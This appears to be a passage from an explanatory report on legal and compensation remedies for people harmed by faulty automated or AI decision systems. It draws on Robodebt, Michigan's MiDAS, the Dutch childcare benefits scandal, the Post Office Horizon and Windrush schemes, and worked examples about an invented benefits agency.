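Reviewers also have to check decisions against the law and the facts instead of the agency's manual. Reviewers who followed the Department of Human Services' instructions would have found that the software had divided by 26 correctly. They should not work for anyone a high error rate would embarrass, which was the problem with quality review at the US veterans' board.

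Appeals can't replace this sample, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a careful agency makes 100,000 decisions against claimants and gets 5% wrong. If 10% of the people it wronged appeal and 1% of the others do, it receives 500 appeals against wrong decisions and 950 against correct ones, so 34% of the appealed decisions are wrong. Suppose a worse agency gets 20% of its decisions wrong, but everyone is equally likely to appeal, so 20% of the appealed decisions are wrong. A rule that stops a system when 10% of its appealed decisions are wrong would stop both, and the careful agency would look worse.

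In Australia, the tribunal overturned 960 benefit-debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals, or 36%, between March 2016 and March 2017, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Most of those decisions were probably made too early to involve Robodebt, so a 10% trigger based on appeals would have gone off under the old process as well, and officials would soon have learned to ignore it. Appeals are much more useful for showing reviewers what kind of mistake to look for.

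### What a court can order

When a claimant proves that an AI system is unlawful, a judge can usually declare it so, cancel the decision about her or order the agency to stop using the system. Deciding what happens to everyone else is harder. In the invented case, the options have very different effects:

| What the court cancels | Wronged people paid | People paid who weren't entitled | Correct awards put in doubt |
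|---|---|---|---|
| One claimant's decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped awards of people with irregular wages | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| All stopped awards | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Every decision the model made | 20,000 | 80,000 | 900,000 |

Cancelling all the model's decisions puts 900,000 correct awards in doubt and helps no more of the wronged people than cancelling only the decisions that stopped awards to people with irregular wages.

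In Robodebt, cancelling every affected decision was the right choice. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, but all the cancelled decisions were debts, so nobody lost anything when the government wrote them off. The choice is harder when people compete for something scarce. If a model wrongly ranked families for public housing, cancelling its decisions could take a flat away from a family that did nothing wrong. A court could instead let that family stay and order the agency to offer the next suitable flats to the families it had wronged.

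Judges can already limit the disruption caused by cancelling a decision. American courts can send a decision back to an agency and leave it in force while the agency reconsiders it, after weighing how serious the error was against the harm of cancelling it. In England and Wales, judges can delay a cancellation or, since 2022, make it apply only to the future. A delay makes sense if the agency needs time to find the affected files, as long as it restores payments while it looks. A future-only order would fix the model but leave all 20,000 people unpaid.

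In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions to protect people who aren't part of the case. The Court left group claims available and didn't decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

A court can choose the narrow option only if someone can identify the affected files. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If the fault first appeared in a March update, a judge could order the agency to reopen only the decisions made since then. The article would also require an agency to repeat a formal process whenever an update in effect changes the rule the system applies. Under that test, replacing human investigators with averages should have needed approval as a new policy, even though the department's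 data matching was old.

The article also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. An audit of the whole system can serve in thousands of cases, which would save judges much work. But deference would be dangerous if the agency controlled the audit. The Department of Human Services could point to an Ombudsman's report, and judges who deferred to the department because of it might have let averaging continue.

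The order should also specify what the agency must do and by when. For the invented agency, a judge could require it to restore the 25,000 awards within two weeks, write to everyone affected, finish reviewing the files within six months and report its progress each month. The agency could stop an award again only after a person had checked that claimant's actual wages. If the agency has lost the records needed for that check, the claimant should keep the money, because otherwise an agency could gain by keeping poor records.

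## Proving the cause and claiming as a group

Somebody has to prove a case against the invented agency before a judge can order it to restore 25,000 awards. On appeal, a claimant only has to show that the decision was wrong. To get compensation for what followed, such as an eviction, she usually has to prove three things, all of which AI makes harder to prove: that someone was at fault, that she suffered damage the law recognises, and that the fault caused the damage.

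Fault normally means a lack of reasonable care. An error alone doesn't prove it, because even a careful agency makes some errors. The claimant needs to know how the supplier tested the model, what the results were and whether anyone acted on them, but she doesn't have the supplier's records. The supplier may also blame the agency for giving the model the wrong wage data, and the agency may blame the supplier for not saying which data the model needed.

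Damage from unpaid benefits is easy to measure, but damage from a rejected job application is much harder to value because most applicants wouldn't have got the job anyway.

To establish cause, a court asks what would have happened without the fault. If the system uses a fixed formula, an expert can correct it and rerun the claimant's file. A language model may give different answers to the same file each time. Suppose the faulty model stops a claimant's award in 60 of 100 runs, and a repaired version stops it in 20. If the repair never makes things worse for her, the fault accounts for 40 of the 60 stops, so the chance that it caused hers is 67%. That is enough in American and English civil courts, which ask whether the fault more likely than not caused the harm. If the repaired version stops her award in 40 runs, the chance is 33% and she loses. Nobody can run this test if the supplier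 has deleted the old model.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

Suppose a phone app that uses AI recommends far too much insulin to a diabetic woman, and she ends up in hospital. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would make her claim much easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so the woman doesn't have to prove fault. She has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this injured her. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

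If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her dose history and a doctor's report, the court can order the maker to disclose what it knows. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present evidence such as test logs in a form she and the judge can understand.

If the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

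Even if the maker discloses everything, the experts might still be unable to explain why the model chose that dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the woman only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. How much the likelihood test helps claimants will depend on how judges interpret "likely". If it means more than 50%, the test would make little difference in England but would help in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

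The directive wouldn't help most of the people in the earlier examples. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, which excludes the 20,000 benefits claimants and the woman whose bank refused her a loan. A victim of a sexual deepfake would need a recognised psychological injury, and would still have to show that the image generator was defective. It is unclear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because it treats software, but not information, as a product.

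The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused a system's output. This could have helped people with financial losses, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These people now depend mainly on national law, data protection law and discrimination law.

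### Three ways to claim together

Even with an easier burden of proof, a claim for $5,000 may not be worth a lawsuit of its own. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge first has to certify the class, which for a damages claim means finding that the members share important questions that one trial can answer, and that these questions outweigh the individual ones. Members are then included unless they opt out, so people who have never heard of the case can receive money from it, but they can also lose their right to sue separately.

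Since 2023, EU law has required member states to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice without naming anyone affected. Getting compensation is harder, and the rules differ between countries. The Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out, whereas German consumers have to join a register, and most people don't sign up when they have to opt in. The EU law also covers only consumers, and someone claiming a state benefit or applying for a job usually isn't acting as one.

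Many American companies make customers and workers agree to individual arbitration and give up class actions. Lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Legal Systems Can Avoid the Pitfalls of Mass Arbitration* describes how more than 5,000 drivers for the food-delivery company DoorDash paid over $1 million to file claims. DoorDash faced nearly $12 million in fees, a little under $2,400 per driver, and refused to pay its share. In early 2020 a federal judge ordered it to proceed with the arbitrations its own contract required.

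This gives claimants bargaining power that comes from the fees and has little to do with the strength of their claims. A company that must pay $2,400 to contest a worthless claim may offer $1,000 to settle it. By 2022, mass arbitration reportedly made up over 80% of the caseload at the two largest American providers. Some companies, reportedly including Amazon, came to prefer class actions.

Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, tried to reduce the cost with test cases. Under its rules, the decisions in three cases governed all the others, although the other claimants had no notice of those cases and no part in them. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the arrangement, partly because the claimants also had no right to obtain evidence and had weaker rights of appeal than the company. An appeals panel could still use test cases for an error that affects many people, if it let everyone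 else see the results and argue that their own cases differ.

### A hiring filter and a chatbot

AI can make group claims easier or harder. When one model replaces many human decision-makers, the people it harms can all base their claims on the same fault. But when a company replaces a standard service with a model that treats each customer differently, customers' claims may have less in common.

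A shared hiring filter can make it easier for the people it rejects to claim as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. One reason was that thousands of local managers had made the decisions, with no common reason behind them. If Wal-Mart had used a single filter, an expert could have tested it for bias once, and every woman it rejected could have used the result as evidence.

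Proving that a hiring filter was biased doesn't show who would have got a job without the bias. Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 older applicants, and the company would have hired 20 of them if the filter had been fair. Each applicant lost, on average, a 2% chance of a job, so there may be no applicant who can prove she lost one, even though the group lost 20. If each job was worth $30,000 to the person who missed out, the group lost $600,000, an average of $600 per applicant.

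The law can avoid this problem by prohibiting the test itself. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans employers from requiring. If that is right, everyone who took the test has the same claim, whatever their score.

Employers may also argue that the software only made recommendations and that their own staff made the decisions. Landlords used a similar defence in lawsuits over RealPage, a company whose software suggests rents. A claim against the supplier, like the one against Workday, partly avoids this argument because the supplier's design choices were the same for everyone.

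Harm from a chatbot is usually less suited to a group claim because its answers vary. Suppose an airline's chatbot advises 50,000 customers about refunds and misleads 5,000 of them. Some of its promises are clearer than others, and some of the customers would have booked anyway. If each customer has to prove that the chatbot misled her and that she relied on its answer, the court may have to read thousands of conversations. Human sales staff also give varied answers, so the chatbot makes a group claim harder mainly if it replaced something uniform, such as a web page.

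The customers would have a better chance if they sued over something that happened before the conversations, such as the airline's failure to test the chatbot's refund answers. They could also use a language model to find the transcripts in which the chatbot promised a refund the airline's policy didn't allow, and have people check a sample. That would help establish what the chatbot told each customer, though not whether she relied on it.

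### Estimating what the agency owes

A random sample of the 100,000 stopped awards, like the one an ombudsman might take, can also show how much the invented agency owes. If 80 of 400 stops, or 20%, were wrong, the margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) ≈ 0.039

so the true error rate is probably between about 16% and 24%. That means 16,000 to 24,000 people lost their awards wrongly. At an average loss of $5,000, the agency owes them between $80 million and $120 million. Checking 1,600 files would narrow the range to between $90 million and $110 million, but would take 4,800 hours instead of 1,200. The average loss is also an estimate, which would widen both ranges somewhat.

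The sample gives a good estimate of the total but identifies only 80 of the people who are owed money. If a judge ordered the agency to pay $100 million and divided it equally among all 100,000 people, those it wronged would get $1,000 each instead of $5,000, and $80 million would go to people who were owed nothing. If all 80 errors involved irregular wages, the judge could divide the money among the 25,000 people with such wages. Each would get $4,000, and $20 million would go to people who were owed nothing.

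American courts have been suspicious of this method. In *Wal-Mart*, a lower court had been willing to try a sample of the women's claims, then use the success rate and average award to calculate what the company owed the whole class. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart had a right to defend itself against each woman's claim. Claimants have reason to object too, since someone who could prove a loss of $5,000 might not want to accept $4,000 so that the court can pay people who lost nothing.

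The reply is that individual trials for everyone will never happen. If each of the 100,000 people had a one-day trial, 20 judges each hearing 200 cases a year would need 25 years. In practice, most people would never sue and the agency would keep their money. A federal judge in Texas faced a smaller version of this problem with 2,298 asbestos claims. He held trials in 160 of them and used the results to set damages for the rest, but an appeals court overturned the plan in 1998.

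The Supreme Court was more receptive to statistical evidence in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant sought pay for time spent putting on protective gear, which the company hadn't recorded. The Court let them use average times from a sample of workers because each could have used the same evidence in an individual lawsuit. Under that test, a claimant whose benefits were stopped couldn't prove her case by showing that 20% of decisions to stop benefits were wrong. If she had irregular wages, an 80% error rate among people like her would be much better evidence, though a judge might still want to see her payslips.

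A sensible compromise is to use the sample to decide how much money the agency must set aside, and the agency's records to decide who gets it. The agency then couldn't save money by making claims difficult, and anyone who lost more than the standard amount could still try to prove it. The two sides can agree to this in a settlement even if a judge couldn't impose it after a trial.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

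Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let MiDAS, its automated system for finding unemployment benefit fraud, impose penalties without any employee checking them. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

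The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Results were better but still very poor in the roughly 28,000 other cases where staff had some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so missing records didn't count against the claimant.

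Michigan eventually reopened cases that nobody had appealed. By August 2017, it had reviewed more than 62,000 of them and reversed about 44,000, and it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The refunds averaged about $470 per reversed case, although in many cases the state had never collected the penalty.

A refund doesn't compensate someone for losing a house. In 2015, people accused through MiDAS brought a class action, arguing that the state had taken their property without a fair process. Their claims were alike because they all concerned that process, but the case still took more than eight years and went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice.

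In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had only six months to give notice of a claim. In 2022 it ruled for the claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, holding that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. The sides agreed on a $20 million settlement that October, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced its final approval in January 2024.

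MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Affected, by the agency's first estimate | About 40,000 |
| Eligible for the settlement | 8,205 |
| Filed a claim | 3,206 |

After about $6.6 million in lawyers' fees and some other costs, $13.2 million remained, or roughly $4,100 per claimant. The 969 people who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy received extra money. One of the claimants' lawyers said every eligible person would receive more than the state had seized. The settlement was a good result for the people who filed claims, but they were only 39% of those eligible and about 8% of those affected.

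One woman drove from Florida to tell the judge that her claim had been wrongly denied. An earlier ruling had found that she left her job voluntarily, which she disputed. The judge apologised and told her he had no authority to change that ruling.

### Finding the owners of 482,000 books

A much larger settlement, with the AI company Anthropic, got a far better response. Three authors sued the company, on behalf of themselves and other copyright owners, for downloading their books from pirate websites, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The case was about copying rather than decisions made by AI, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to find and pay a very large group.

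Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million books, including duplicates. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that a book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. This left about 482,000 works. The administrators could check each book against records without determining what a model had learned from it. Authors kept their right to sue over anything the company's models produce. Including those claims would have raised different questions for each book.

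The settlement's administrator gathered contact details from writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers. Its notices reached the owners of 99.5% of the works (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Owners claimed 449,731 works (Class Counsel, *Status Report*, 2026), or about 93% of the list.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Michigan's 39%, because it counts books instead of people and one publisher can claim for thousands of books. But the gap probably has other causes too. Publishers have staff to fill in forms, and everyone knew that a book was worth about $3,000. Michigan was looking for people who had been out of work almost a decade earlier, some of whom had since lost their homes.

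The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, but the judge cut their fees to about $102 million, or 6.8%. The first payment is about $2,204 per work. Anthropic owes a final $450 million by September 2027, which should bring the total to roughly $3,100 per work. In November 2026, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments. If a book's owners disagree about how to divide the money, they have to wait until they agree or a court-appointed official decides.

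The settlement's rule for counting books was easy to apply but produced some harsh results. Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* reports that one author had published 40 novels under a single copyright registration, so the settlement counted them as one work. At $3,100 per work, she would get $3,100 instead of $124,000.

The invented agency has better records than the book settlement's administrators did. It knows the names and addresses of everyone whose award it stopped, and probably still has their bank details. It could therefore pay the 25,000 people with irregular wages without asking them to file claims, and ask for evidence only from those who say they lost more.

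## Compensation schemes for thousands of people

The invented agency can use its own records to repay missed benefits, but those records don't show who was evicted, borrowed at high interest or lost a job because the money stopped. A compensation scheme can cover those losses too, but governments have usually set these schemes up hurriedly after a scandal, with little idea how many people would apply.

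### The choices every scheme makes

The agency that caused the harm could run the compensation scheme itself. It has the files and could start within weeks, but the people it wronged may not trust it, and it saves money each time it rejects a claim. An independent body is easier to trust but takes longer to set up, and it still needs the agency's files.

The rules must then define who qualifies. The agency could compensate only the 20,000 people whose benefits it wrongly stopped, or it could also compensate people affected indirectly, such as a sister who lent one of them money for rent.

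Compensation schemes also need a standard of proof. Britain's Windrush scheme compensates people who lived in the country lawfully but lost jobs, homes or benefits because they couldn't prove it. For some losses, it at first required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. The Home Office dropped this in October 2020 and now requires only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, according to *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The Ministry of Defence is more generous to veterans harmed by the armed forces' former ban on LGBT people, accepting a veteran's account unless it finds contrary evidence.

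A scheme can pay fixed amounts or assess each person's loss, and it can pay people automatically or require them to apply. It also needs an appeals process that people aren't afraid to use. The British government has agreed that some claimants in its Post Office schemes can go back to their earlier offer if an appeal panel awards them less.

### Tariff or individual assessment

Suppose half of the 20,000 people lost $2,000 each and the other half lost $8,000 each, for a total of $100 million. Suppose also that assessing each person's loss costs the scheme $2,000 in staff time and expert reports.

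| Method | Paid to claimants | Cost of assessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everyone | $100 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| Flat $5,000 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Choice of $5,000 or an assessment | $130 million | $20 million | $150 million |
| Choice of $3,000 or an assessment | $110 million | $20 million | $130 million |

If half the claimants lost $2,000 each and the other half lost $8,000 each, a flat $5,000 is the cheapest method, but it overpays the first half by $3,000 each and underpays the second half by the same amount. Letting people choose between $5,000 and an assessment costs the most. Those who lost $2,000 take the $5,000, and only those who lost $8,000 ask for an assessment, so underpayments no longer offset the overpayments.

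With a floor of $3,000, the scheme overpays the 10,000 people who lost $2,000 by $1,000 each. This costs $10 million but saves $20 million in assessment costs. A flat payment is cheaper than an assessed one if it is less than the loss plus the cost of assessing it, which here is $2,000 + $2,000 = $4,000. If the floor were below $2,000, everyone would ask for an assessment and the scheme would save nothing.

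The floor also shortens the queue. If assessors finish 200 cases a week, 20,000 cases take nearly two years and 10,000 take one.

Some people who lost $8,000 will accept $3,000 because they need money now or can't face the forms. If 3,000 people do this, the scheme saves another $21 million, but those people miss out on $15 million they were owed. A scheme that comes in under budget may have underpaid the people who were harmed most. Paying everyone the floor at once, and letting them claim the rest later, would remove much of the pressure to settle.

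### The Dutch recovery operation

After its childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands paid a flat sum and also assessed everybody. The National Ombudsman had called for compensation in 2017, but large-scale payments began only after a parliamentary inquiry in 2020.

AI played a limited part in the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model rated applicants as riskier if they weren't Dutch citizens, which the data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. But it was officials who stopped the payments, the strict reading of the benefit law produced the huge debts, and many families, such as those at the Eindhoven childminding agency, came under suspicion without the model. Parents didn't have to show that the model had selected them to get compensation, which was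 sensible because few could have found out.

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Parents got this after a brief first check. An individual assessment could then raise the amount, and parents with still larger losses could afterwards claim additional damages.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but roughly 69,500 had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. The large minimum payment probably contributed, since it was worth as much to a parent who had repaid €2,000 as to one who had repaid €30,000. Many people also learned only from the news that the authority might have wronged them.

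Staff finished assessing the applications at the end of 2025, five years after the promise, according to a government letter of February 2026 (Officiële bekendmakingen). By then the average victim had received €40,400, according to the copy of the letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). About 60% of recognised victims received only the €30,000 minimum after their assessment, the government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply that the other 40% received an average of about €56,000.

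For six in ten victims, the assessment brought no money beyond the €30,000. It may have helped them in other ways, such as by giving an account of what had gone wrong in their case. But while staff worked through these files, parents with much larger losses were waiting in the same queue. The government could have paid the €30,000 first and then assessed only those who said they had lost more.

In 2020 the government had set aside about €500 million. By March 2026 it had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, which also covers expenses such as help for children and administration.

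The last stage is unfinished. According to Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Toeslagen* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible, the government adopted a committee's advice to cut the routes to additional damages to two, with one set of flat rates for both. So even the stage meant for individual losses has moved towards a tariff. Parents had made more than 20,000 applications for these damages by 1 June 2026, and officials expected more. The government also aimed to settle all objections to the individual assessments by the end of 2026. The rate of objections had fallen from 24% to 17%, according to 1848, a website of Dutch parliamentary documents.

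### The Post Office schemes

Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, was conventional software, not AI, but it repeated the same kinds of error across thousands of cases, showing losses that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted 700 people over apparent losses and made thousands more repay them with their own money.

The government and the Post Office set up separate schemes for people who had been convicted, people who had sued as a group and everyone else. The group had won a £42.75 million settlement in 2019, but most of it went to the company that financed the case. By the end of July 2026, the schemes had paid about £1.67 billion to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The table also shows the National Audit Office's figures for average waits in January 2026.

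| Scheme | Claims settled by July 2026 | Fixed sum | Wait for the fixed sum | Wait with full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | 12,260 of 14,609 | £75,000 | 95 working days | 247 working days |
| Group Litigation Order Scheme | 457 of 486 | £75,000 | 24 working days | 147 working days |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | 505 of 535 | £600,000 | 81 working days | No cases |

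The Group Litigation Order Scheme looks the fastest partly because its processing time is counted only from when the claim is complete. Claimants waited 224 working days from registration for a fixed sum and 521 for a full assessment. The longest case in the Shortfall Scheme took 1,395 working days, more than five years.

The Post Office expected a few hundred claims when it opened the Shortfall Scheme in 2020. It got 2,417 by the first deadline and had to stop processing them because it couldn't afford to pay. The government took over the cost, and in March 2024 it added the £75,000 fixed sum. The Post Office wrote to 19,700 possible claimants late that year. Eligible claims rose from 4,267 at the end of October 2024 to 12,463 by January 2026. The letters advertised the fixed sum, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the contact itself and how much to the money.

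The fixed sum of £75,000 is generous by the standards of the worked example. Full assessments in the Shortfall Scheme, including early ones, had averaged £58,000, so many people who take the fixed sum probably get more than they would have from an assessment. People with the largest losses still ask for an assessment, and those whose assessments exceeded £75,000 got £226,000 on average. The government accepted the extra cost because fixed sums are quicker. It also spent about £120 million on top-ups for people who had already settled, who would otherwise have lost out by claiming early.

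The £600,000 offer to people with quashed convictions is harder to judge. By January 2026, everyone paid by the Convictions Redress Scheme had accepted it. In an earlier scheme for people in the same position, roughly nine chose a full assessment and received an average of £1.4 million. Those nine probably had unusually large losses, but some who took the £600,000 may have given up a great deal of money to be finished with the Post Office.

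First offers weren't always fair, either. In the Group Litigation Order Scheme, 43% of settled claims were settled after the claimant challenged the first offer. The government pays for claimants' lawyers throughout that scheme, so they were in a good position to challenge. In the Shortfall Scheme, claimants get funded legal advice only after a fully assessed offer. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that the lawyers who helped run the Horizon schemes had cost £126.1 million by that date, excluding the claimants' own lawyers.

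### Windrush

Far fewer people than expected applied to the Windrush scheme, which opened in April 2019. Applications fell from about 200 a month to fewer than 50 within a year. Some people feared that contacting the Home Office, which had caused the harm, would lead to deportation. Others thought the likely payment wasn't worth the effort. An advertising campaign made little difference, but applications rose after December 2020, when the Home Office raised the top payment for the effect on someone's life from £10,000 to £100,000.

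The Windrush Compensation Scheme had received 11,475 claims by January 2026 and closed 9,224 of them. About a third of the closed claims led to a payment, averaging £32,100, while 56% ended with an award of £0. The Home Office says many of these applicants had lost no money or had suffered things the scheme doesn't cover, such as racism when they arrived. The Windrush Commissioner, appointed by the government to speak for the victims, plans to check a sample of the refusals, which is the right way to test that explanation.

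By March 2026 the Windrush scheme had paid more than £127 million, according to a House of Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Windrush Compensation Scheme*. Peers in the debate complained of inconsistent decisions, even between siblings. The average time to conclude an eligible claim fell from 14 months in 2020 to five months in 2025, helped by more staff and a single caseworker for each person. But 42 of the 528 claims in progress in January 2026 had been open for more than a year.

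The Home Office doesn't pay for lawyers to prepare these claims because it intended the scheme to be simple enough to use without them. Shaila Pal, who directs a legal clinic at King's College London, told MPs that awards of around £11,000 can rise to around £80,000 with legal support. Lawyers may take on the claims that the Home Office has undervalued most, so an average claimant would probably gain less. Still, legal support shouldn't make nearly that much difference in a scheme simple enough to use without it.

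### Who should run a scheme

The Public Accounts Committee's *Government compensation schemes* (9 September 2026) collected complaints about all of these British schemes. The committee of MPs surveyed people with experience of the schemes, and 76% called the claim process distressing or retraumatising. Over half (53%) found the required evidence unreasonable or too difficult to obtain, and the same share said that nobody regularly told them about timescales and next steps.

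The survey can't show how common these experiences are among all claimants. The committee reached its 572 respondents through organisations that represent or support victims, and people with a grievance may be more likely to belong to such groups and to reply. Most respondents had applied to the scheme for NHS patients infected by contaminated blood and their families, many of whom have waited decades. Someone claiming for a few months of missed benefits would have less to relive, but the complaints about silence and repeated requests for documents would probably still apply, because they concern how officials handle a claim.

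The committee wants an independent body to design and run all such schemes. The government had promised a statement on the idea by summer 2026 but hadn't made one by the time the committee reported. Departments gave the MPs different answers. The Home Office thought the body that caused the harm should put it right. The business department admitted that letting the Post Office run the Shortfall Scheme had been a mistake. The Cabinet Office worried that a single body couldn't tailor schemes to different groups of victims, but said it was open-minded.

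Independence wouldn't solve every problem. Of the seven schemes that the National Audit Office examined, only the infected blood scheme has an independent body, and its claimants made up most of the unhappy respondents. A permanent body's bigger advantage may be experience. The Post Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence each misjudged how many people would apply or how quickly, and a team that had already run three schemes would be less likely to make that mistake. A permanent body could also have forms, staff and identity checks ready before the next AI system fails.

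The National Audit Office recommended a standing body in 2024. In its April 2026 report, it found that newer schemes used lessons from older ones, such as offering fixed sums from the start, but that no central team was keeping this knowledge. It also concluded that those running schemes must accept some risk of overpaying people or paying some who don't qualify. By February 2026, seven schemes had paid about £3.5 billion of an expected £14.9 billion.

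In the National Audit Office's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails* (2026), Gareth Davies, who heads the office, and the ombudsman Paula Sussex argue that a scheme isn't a success if the people it is for can't or don't use it. They want departments to share evidence the state already holds instead of asking victims for it again. For the invented agency, that would include the wage records its model misread.

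### Schemes that were quicker or reached more people

The US Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001. By the time it closed in 2004, it had paid about $7 billion to 5,560 claimants, and 97% of the families of those killed had taken part. Families didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they gave up the right to sue the airlines. The fund published tables of likely awards by age and income, and staff helped families apply. Anyone who thought the table didn't fit their case could ask for a hearing.

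The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had advantages that an AI scheme would lack. The authorities knew who most of the dead were, and everyone knew what had killed them. Death awards averaged about $2 million, so spending even $20,000 to assess each claim would have added only 1% to the cost. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million, mainly because the law required the fund to replace lost earnings. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, later argued that any future fund should pay every family the same amount.

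The US vaccine injury programme, which began in 1988, shows how a scheme can make causation easier to prove. Its table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each injury must appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The invented agency could likewise presume that any decision by its model to stop an award between March and June was wrong if the claimant's monthly wages had varied by more than a fifth.

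The programme has paid more than $5 billion, but many cases take years, even though the law sets a target of 240 days for a decision. Patients whose injuries aren't on the table have to prove the cause with experts, much as they would in court. The law allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide the cases. The $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering hasn't changed since 1986.

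Britain's motor finance scheme puts more of the work on the companies. For years, lenders paid car dealers commission that many borrowers didn't know about, and some let dealers earn more by setting a higher interest rate. In October 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed a scheme for about 14 million loans made since 2007, with an average payment of around £700. Under the plan, lenders search their own records, use the regulator's formula to work out what they owe, and write to the borrowers. For most loans, the formula averages the commission and the estimated extra interest, then adds interest for the delay. The regulator expected about 85% of eligible borrowers to take part.

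Using a computer to calculate each person's amount from existing records nearly removes the trade-off between tariffs and assessments. If calculating a loss cost $20 instead of $2,000, all 20,000 people in the worked example could get the right amount for $100.4 million in total. This works for overcharged interest and missed benefits but not for an eviction, which the agency's files don't record. Companies that calculate their own debts also have a reason to understate them, so the regulator needs to recalculate a random sample.

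### A no-fault fund for AI

All of these schemes were set up after the harm. Some lawyers and politicians have proposed a permanent fund for AI, which would pay injured people regardless of who was at fault. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider a fund for robots, alongside compulsory insurance. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, because patients will struggle to show who was careless when nobody can fully explain the system's output. Developers would pay for such a fund through a levy.

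A no-fault fund would help most when there is nobody to sue, such as when a start-up's chatbot gives dangerous advice and the company then goes bankrupt. Claimants would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. A rejected job applicant would find it as hard as in court to prove that she lost the job because of a faulty filter.

The main objection is that developers who share the bill have less reason to prevent harm. Suppose ten suppliers of equal size split the fund's costs equally. If one spent $30 million on better testing and prevented $90 million of losses, its share would fall by only $9 million, leaving it $21 million worse off. The vaccine programme has a mild form of this problem, because it taxes each dose 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, regardless of who made the vaccine or how safe it is.

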